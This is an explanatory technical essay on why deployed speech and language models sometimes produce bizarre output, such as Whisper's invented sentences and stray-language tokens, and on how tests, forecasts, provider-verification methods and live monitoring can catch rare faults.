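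Even a working model can give the wrong token the highest probability. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where a token in the wrong language was among the candidates for sampling in Qwen3-8B. The wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, so greedy decoding would have chosen it in those cases. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so the model usually had a good alternative even when it ranked the wrong-language token first. The prompts came from a dataset that the researchers used to provoke such switches, so the figures don't measure how often switches happen in ordinary use.

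The third test may show that both the data and the reward contributed. Without some Thai text in pretraining, there would be no habit for the reward to amplify. Comparing more than two checkpoints also helps. *OLA* (2026) found stray Chinese and Cyrillic text in answers to questions that mixed Korean and English, and cites an earlier finding that such switches are more common after extra pretraining meant to transfer a model to a new language. Comparing the model only before and after reward training would miss the effect of that extra pretraining.

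### The sentences that Whisper invents

Whisper transcribes most speech accurately but sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. These errors have several possible causes. The encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and the decoder, which works much like a language model, writes the transcript from them one token at a time.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's Whisper service to transcribe 13,140 short recordings in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings were of 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for recordings where the two transcripts differed and at least one had more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and found that Whisper had invented text for 187, or 1.4% of all the recordings. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter",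 and Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in one run and one about egg wash in the other.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text to be harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or sending readers to a website. Most of the invented text was fluent, but some transcripts repeated the same words over and over. The method misses text that Whisper invents identically both times, so it probably undercounts stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching!".

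In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. In the spring, the same segments had done so in 312 of 374 runs (83%), so chance can't explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to updates that OpenAI made in late November, but a customer can't tell whether such an update changed the weights or the software around them.

Pauses seem to contribute to invented text. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from people without it, and people with aphasia were silent for 41% of the recorded time, compared with 15% for the others. But within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for people with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others). The researchers also fitted a logistic regression that adjusts for age, education and the number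 of words spoken. In that regression, raising the share of silence from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28. This effect is modest, and slow speakers may differ from fast ones in ways the regression leaves out.

A controlled test would add silence to a recording and leave the speech unchanged. Zolkepli did something close to this with 6,267 clips of synthetic speech, adding two seconds of faint room noise before and after each phrase. With Whisper large-v3, the share of transcripts more than twice as long as the phrase rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. The added noise therefore had little effect, though pauses in the middle of a sentence might do more harm.

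Six rival services, two of them from Google, invented no text on the same 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because it used only recordings on which Whisper had already failed. Later studies found the problem in other systems. *HALAS* (2026) tested seven recent recognisers on company earnings calls, and all of them invented text, with some overlap in the phrases. Four speech systems tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise.

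### Do subtitle credits explain the phrases?

Whisper often transcribes silence as oddly specific text. Healy (2025), in *The Sound of Silence*, quotes users who got "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic and a 2017 subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German. One user suggests that Whisper was trained on subtitled videos, in which credits often appear at the end over silence, music or applause.

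The wording almost certainly comes from the training text, because a network is unlikely to produce a real broadcaster's credit by chance. It is less certain that the credits are why Whisper writes anything at all over silence. As with Google Translate's prophecies, removing the credits from the training data might only change the wording.

OpenAI's published account of the training makes the second part plausible. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers cut the audio into 30-second pieces and paired each with the text shown during that time. A credit shown over silence would therefore become a mismatched example unless a filter removed it. The developers also found many badly aligned transcripts when they inspected their sources. But they included some pieces without speech and trained Whisper to mark them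 with a special token, so it had some correct examples of silence.

Early versions of Whisper also guessed the names of speakers, usually wrongly, because many training transcripts label who is talking. Radford and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models on transcripts without such labels, and the guessing stopped. An equivalent test for the credits would be to remove them from the training set and retrain, but outsiders can't do this because OpenAI hasn't released the training set.

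*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) mentions a rival hypothesis, that Whisper saw too few silent recordings with blank transcripts. The developers of the Swedish model added 100 hours of such recordings to their own training data. Training four models, with or without credits and with few or many correctly labelled silences, could separate the two explanations. Given a silent recording, the model trained without credits and with few silences should leave the transcript blank if credits cause the error, but write some other text if the cause is too little exposure to silence.

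Zolkepli's main experiment comes closest to this. It compared 33 pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in each pair were trained on ordinary speech and on noise, music and silence labelled with a blank transcript. They differed only in that one was also trained on 22,845 clips in which synthetic voices said phrases that Whisper typically invents. Zolkepli tested the models on 4,421 real recordings without speech. The original large-v3 wrote words on 99.9% of them. Among models trained without the spoken phrases, those that kept their accuracy on English speech still wrote words on 80% to 98%. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the spoken phrases wrote words on fewer recordings, by a median of 11.8 percentage points.

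Every model trained on the same number of clips, so the quieter models trained on fewer blank examples, about 7,500 instead of 12,300. A shortage of blank examples so can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model learns to ignore noise better when its training also includes the same phrases in real speech. But the experiment has no control in which the synthetic voices say ordinary sentences, so adding any speech might have produced the same gain. The experiment also repairs a model that was already trained, so it gives weaker evidence about what went wrong in the original training.

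Zolkepli concludes that the fault lies in the weights and not in the decoding. The experiment shows that the weights matter, since changing them while keeping greedy decoding fixed changed the result. It doesn't rule out decoding, because Zolkepli planned 34 tests of different decoding settings but hadn't run them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Barański and colleagues, that the rate of inventions varies with the length of the recording, as a sign that decoding plays a role. This is weak evidence, because a longer recording is also a different input, which could itself change the rate.

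Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, looked for a link with unfamiliar input in 20 speech models. They measured the distance between two collections of recordings as

(1/L) × Σₗ ‖average activity in layer l for A − average activity in layer l for B‖²

where L is the number of layers. The further a collection was from LibriSpeech, a set of clearly read audiobooks, the more text the models invented, with a correlation of 0.91. But Whisper didn't learn from LibriSpeech, so this is a distance from clear reading and not from Whisper's own training data. The collections furthest away may simply be harder to hear.

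The same study offers better evidence that the training data isn't the only cause. A language model classified whisper-tiny's output on recordings from homes as containing invented text in 41.9% of cases, and whisper-medium's in 16.2%. OpenAI trained both on the same data, so the size of the network must matter too.

### Tracing an output to its source

Some tools search the training text for the words of an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works on trillions of tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, the tool can look up a phrase in a trillion tokens with about 40 comparisons. It finds the longest passages that occur word for word in both the output and the training text, then ranks the documents containing them by how well they match.

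A match proves that the model had the opportunity to learn the words, but not that the document caused the output. The more common the phrase, the weaker the evidence. The Thai word for "hello", for example, would occur in any corpus with Thai in it, regardless of why it appeared in an English answer. A match for "Nancy Qunqar" would be far more informative about where the wording came from, but only retraining Whisper without the matching text could show whether it would then output nothing.

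Finding no match doesn't rule out the training data either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code in which someone had renamed the variables. The new names break the exact match into fragments that also occur in many other programs. OLMoTrace therefore ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did for passages of more than 15 tokens, though it did better on passages of seven tokens. Finding almost no occurrences of a token in the training text can also be a sign that it is a glitch token.

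Other methods look inside the network. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) split the activity of Whisper's encoder into features, which are patterns that are active only a few at a time. A small group of these features indicated whether Whisper would invent text for a recording without speech. Adjusting them lowered large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%. The encoder's output therefore already differs when Whisper is likely to invent text, but this doesn't show why training produced a decoder that writes text in response.

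Researchers can also repair the same fault in different places. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that changes to a few attention heads removed over 80% of the inventions on recordings without speech. According to *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), *Calm-Whisper* attributed more than 75% of the inventions to 3 of the decoder's 20 heads. In Zolkepli's experiments, however, fine-tuning only the attention layers with the spoken phrases left models writing words on 76% to 91% of the recordings. The range was 24% to 81% when fine-tuning also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The two projects used different recordings and training methods, so their results don't contradict each other. Each shows that a repair can work in a particular place, which is not enough to conclude that the fault is in the heads or in the feed-forward layers.

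The effects of damaging part of the network are similarly hard to interpret. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last block of the encoder in two other speech recognisers. This changed nearly every transcript, whereas bypassing the middle blocks had little effect. The new transcripts were garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 that the researchers had judged was a fluent invention. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the audio signal is a precondition for invented sentences but not their whole cause. Neither recogniser has a decoder like Whisper's, which may be what produces a sentence when the signal is lost.

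## How can tests find rare bizarre outputs in a deployed model?

Diagnosis starts from a bizarre output that somebody has already seen. A developer would rather find the fault before users do, but a fault that affects few requests is easy to miss by chance. Suppose each request fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1,000 requests all succeed, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the solution of

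(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 0.3%. In 10 million requests, that rate would mean 30,000 degenerate replies. More generally, n successes in a row leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n.

| True failure rate | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
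| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 |

These are minimum figures, because somebody also has to recognise the failure.

### When failures come in clusters

The calculation can be wrong if failures depend on which server handles the request. Suppose a service has 100 servers, and one of them garbles half of its replies, so 0.5% of all replies are garbled. If 1,000 test requests go to servers at random, the tester has a 99% chance of seeing the fault. But many services send follow-up messages to the same server, as Anthropic's software tended to do during its routing error in 2025. A tester who sends all 1,000 requests in one session then has a 99% chance of reaching only a healthy server. Opening 300 separate sessions and sending five requests in each would find the fault about 95% of the time.

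Failures can also cluster by time of day, if a fault appears only when the servers are busy, or by the platform people use to reach the model. Anthropic reports that the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, compared with 16% on its own service in the worst hour. Someone who tested only through Vertex AI would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

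### What an average score hides

Developers often compare two versions of a model by their average scores on a benchmark. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing error did at first, and halves the model's accuracy on them. The average then falls by at most 0.4 percentage points, or by 0.32 points if the normal accuracy is 80%. A test with 500 questions at 80% accuracy has a standard error of

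√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

so the drop is much smaller than the test's ordinary random variation.

A more sensitive comparison gives both versions the same questions and looks only at those that just one version gets right. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical test from 1947 for this purpose. If the new version is no worse, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. For example, suppose two versions answer 10,000 questions, each gets about half right, and they disagree on 1,000. The old version is right on 550 of these and the new one on 450, a drop of one percentage point. A fair coin would produce such a lopsided result less than 0.1% of the time. A test that compared only the two averages, ignoring that the questions were the same, would put the probability of a drop this large arising by chance at about 8%.

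In one test by Kübler and colleagues, storing part of Llama-3.1-8B's attention calculation with fewer bits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. A drop that clear would arise by chance about once in 59,000 tests. Their method could also detect drops of only 0.3 points, and it did not flag changes that in theory don't affect the model's output. They recommend removing questions on which the original and modified models always agree, because those questions contribute nothing to the test. Doing so could cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions.

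Even this comparison needs many questions to find a very rare fault. If rounding and other noise make the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a drop of 0.32 points with 95% probability takes about 106,000 questions, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the faulty replies contain something that normal ones never do, such as a stray Thai word, about 375 requests are enough to see one. But a test for a specific symptom finds only that symptom, so it would not have caught Anthropic's routing error if the misrouted requests simply got worse answers.

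### Why Anthropic's tests missed its faults

Before the faults of 2025, Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also read samples of replies and released changes to a small "canary" group first. The company says its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that writes one wrong token partway through a calculation may correct itself and still get full marks from a test that grades only the final answer.

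Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so they often couldn't examine the failures. On 29 August, the company made a seemingly routine change to how it spread traffic between servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change. It had made an existing fault much more common without altering the model, so testing the model before release couldn't have prevented the increase.

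Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. Live tests matter for routing errors because a test on a separate machine never passes through the faulty router. The company also promised better tools for investigating user complaints without weakening privacy.

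Complaints were again hard to interpret in spring 2026, when three changes to Anthropic's products each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This time Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers running the models were unaffected, perhaps because it had better server tests. But those tests didn't cover the products built on the models, and the complaints still lasted six weeks.

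### A test for each cause

Looking for one symptom takes much less work than monitoring an average, so it makes sense to design a separate test for each known cause.

A tester can check for adversarial sensitivity without knowing the right answers. The tester takes a few hundred real requests and writes several versions of each that should lead to the same answer or a predictably different one. For example, changing the spacing shouldn't affect an answer, and reversing a list of prices shouldn't affect their total. A model that is working properly may still vary its wording, so the tester should compare the final answers or the meaning. Sending each original request twice also helps, because it shows how often answers differ when the request stays the same. If answers disagree 3% of the time for identical requests and 11% of the time for altered ones, the alterations account for about eight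 percentage points.

Developers should test and score unfamiliar inputs separately. They can divide the test set by language, length, type of document or type of camera, and check the worst group's score as well as the average. Testing 300 examples in each group gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects 1% of that group. The tests should include silence for a speech recogniser, gibberish for a translator, and the same question placed in texts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Developers who train several copies of a model with different seeds should test them all, because copies with equal scores on ordinary inputs may fail on different unfamiliar ones.

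Glitch tokens are unusual because a tester can check all of them. The tester asks the model to repeat every token in its vocabulary and flags the ones it can't. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this takes 150,000 short requests. Someone with access to the weights can use Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators to test only the 3,000 most suspicious tokens, but will miss a few. The tester has to repeat the scan whenever the tokenizer or the model changes. Because the scan uses only one simple task, it may miss tokens that cause trouble only in longer texts.

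Faults in decoding mostly show up in long replies, because small risks add up with every token. A tester could generate 20 replies to each of 100 prompts, including hard ones, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with the same length limit as the live service. Software can then count loops, empty replies and words in the wrong script across the 8,000 replies. Loops that become rarer as the temperature rises, or stray words that become more common, suggest a decoding problem. The tester should also check facts in a sample of the replies, since Ivgi and colleagues found that higher temperatures replaced repeated items with invented ones.

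To find serving faults, an engineer can run the same weights on every type of chip in use and on a slow reference implementation. The engineer should feed each machine the same fixed texts and record the next-token probabilities at every position, along with the tokens that survive top-k or top-p filtering. Comparing finished replies word for word would cause many false alarms, because rounding alone can change the wording even when nothing is broken. Small differences in probability are normal, but if the reference gives a token a probability of 99% and another chip's filter has removed it, there is a fault. The engineer should also vary the batch size and switch off the debugging tools, because Anthropic's compiler fault depended on both.

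Odd habits from post-training can be found by counting words. The developer gives the same prompts to the models from before and after the training stage, and counts how many replies contain each word. If the counts are a before and b after, a rough measure of how surprising the increase is would be

(b − a) / √(a + b)

If 20 replies contain "goblin" before training and 55 do afterwards, the measure is 4.0. That would be very strong evidence if "goblin" were the only word tested. In a search through 50,000 words, however, about one would reach this level by chance, so the developer should confirm the increase on fresh prompts. The developer should also count replies rather than mentions, because a reply that mentions one goblin often mentions several. OpenAI first looked for goblins because a researcher had already noticed them. A count of all words might have found the raccoons and pigeons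 too, without anyone suspecting them.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A model can have a small probability of failing on a request and still pass every test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to predict failures across many more requests than were tested. They studied how often models would give dangerous chemical or biological information, or choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

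For each query in a sample, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can calculate p from the model's token probabilities without ever generating that sentence. They then convert p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and rank the queries by score. A theory of extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

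In the following example, the first two rows come from a sample of 1,000 queries. Each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third.

| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest query | Probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close across sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

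These forecasts are useful but rough, and they depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues tested them on at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample contained, while a popular chatbot may get billions. The forecasts also rely on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

They didn't try the method on degenerate output, which is harder to define as a single sentence. It might work for stray foreign words, because the developer can add up the probabilities of all Thai tokens at each position in an English reply. For word salad or loops, the developer would probably have to generate many replies to each query and count the failures, which takes much more compute. The method is unlikely to help with a server fault that occurs regardless of the query, because the riskiest queries in the sample are then little help in predicting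 the risk of later ones.

Such forecasts would be more practical if estimating p for each query took less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to do this and tests it on 309 questions about harmful subjects, each in 25 paraphrases. Estimates from 30% of these 7,725 queries gave reliable predictions for the other 70%. This test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the sample. It was easier still if paraphrases of the same question ended up in both sets.

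### Is the provider still serving the same model?

All this testing is of little use if the provider later replaces the model or compresses it without telling anyone. Several statistical tests can help a customer find out. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from a provider and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which both have the same token, then calculated

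distance = similarity within sample A + similarity within sample B − 2 × similarity between A and B

using average similarities. If replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and replies from different sources agree at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether this is unusual, the researchers repeatedly compared samples that both came from the trusted copy. The test detected changes such as compression or hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had published.

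A difference doesn't prove that a provider is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances even between copies of the same model when one ran at a reputable provider, apparently because the serving software differed. The test also detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

Newer tests try to allow for honest differences in settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that answer only some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each reply. The surprise of a token is −log of its probability. For a whole reply, the score is

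z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of the surprise)

where the sums run over the tokens. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift the scores of all replies together, so the tester first chooses the temperature that centres them on zero. Replies that still score above 3 probably came from another model. If there are more of them than 16 to 19 honest configurations would normally produce, the provider fails the test.

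With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Adapted versions of two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, had a 0% detection rate when set to allow the same range of honest settings. Even with 400 requests, the new test never detected an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform answering 10% of requests with default settings.

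This score could also help find some degenerate outputs, though *API-TAIL* does not test this. Word salad should have very high surprise under a healthy copy of the model, but a repetition loop passes the test because the model gives its tokens high probability. If the next token in a loop has a probability of 99%, its surprise is 0.01, below the expected surprise of about 0.06, so the loop lowers the reply's score.

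Someone without the weights can use a cheaper method. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as choosing a number, a letter or a colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so these frequencies can help identify a model. In trials with 16 models, a test with five questions and 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and usually detected when one model had been completely replaced by another. Some models also failed the test after minor changes to their settings, and the test can't identify the reason for a failure. A dishonest provider could recognise the questions and send only those to the right model. The one-word answers are also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only in long replies.

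*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes over time using prompts on which two next tokens have almost the same logit. To find them, the method sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different answers. These prompts are very sensitive to changes in the model. If the logit of one token rises by 0.1, its probability goes from 50% to only 52.5% at temperature 1, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.01.

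For most of the services tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the monitoring afterwards cost about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier method that used only the text of replies. However, a new chip or numerical routine could also break a near-tie without making the answers any worse, so an alarm from this test is a reason to repeat the other tests, not evidence of a fault.

### Watching the live service

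Some faults appear only after release, so the operator also has to check real replies. Software can flag replies that repeat a long passage many times or contain text in a script that neither the user nor the answer needs. Both checks will flag some good replies, such as a table of repeated digits or an English answer that quotes a Thai law in Thai.

The rate of flags is more informative than any single flag. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests an hour and its character detector flags 0.1% of healthy replies. The operator can expect about 100 flags an hour, usually varying by 10 or so. A fault that garbles another 0.05% of replies adds 50 flags, which is far outside the normal range, although two thirds of all flags are still false alarms. If the fault is on one of 100 servers, that server's flags jump from about 1 an hour to about 51. To see this, the operator has to record which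 server, chip, model version and settings produced each reply.

A limit on the length of replies stops loops from running forever, but each loop still wastes computation until it reaches the limit. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured looping in models that read text from scanned pages (optical character recognition, or OCR). They work for Dharma-AI, which sells such models. They counted a reply as degenerate if it hit the limit of 8,192 tokens and contained repeated passages. By this measure, the larger of their two final models looped on 0.40% of test pages and the smaller on 0.20%.

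These rates correspond to two pages and one page out of only 496. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as high as about 1.3% and 1.0%, and the test can't show which model loops less. (For the larger model before compression, the paper gives 0.40% in one place and 0.60% in another, a difference of one page.) The evidence that the paper's training method reduces loops is stronger. Like Lee and colleagues' method, it trains a model on pairs of replies, with loops among the rejected ones. For a small Gemma model, this reduced looping from 80 pages (16.13%) to 20 (4.03%).

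To measure how much time loops add, Cardoso and colleagues ran another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three collections of pages, with up to 30 requests at a time. They then estimated how long the work would have taken if each looping request had lasted as long as the average request that didn't loop.

| Collection | Actual running time | Estimate without loops | Time saved | Healthy requests slower during a loop |
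|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 10.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 11.2 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 3.6% | 71% |
| 3 | 7.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 42.5% | 15% |

Loops can slow down other people's requests because a long reply takes up memory that the chip could otherwise use for them. The last column may overstate this effect, since the pages processed during a loop may have been harder for other reasons. The 42.5% also wouldn't apply to a busy service, because the computer spent almost three minutes at the end of that collection only on loops, when a busy service would have had new requests to process. Still, a detector that stops a loop after 600 tokens instead of 8,192 would avoid most of the waste.

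User reports can reveal faults that nobody has written a detector for. They are slow, though, because early complaints look much like the usual ones, as Anthropic found in August 2025. A report is more useful if a button in the app attaches the conversation and the technical record of the reply. Reporting this way also gives engineers permission to read the conversation, which Anthropic's privacy rules otherwise restrict.

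If flags or complaints rise after a change, the quickest response is usually to reverse the change, even before anyone understands the fault. Reversing it on half of the servers first also tests whether the change caused the problem. If it did, the problem should disappear on those servers and continue on the others. This works best if the operator makes one change at a time. Before the rollback, the operator should save the failing requests with their full prompts, settings and random seeds, since the fault may be impossible to reproduce once the old software is back.
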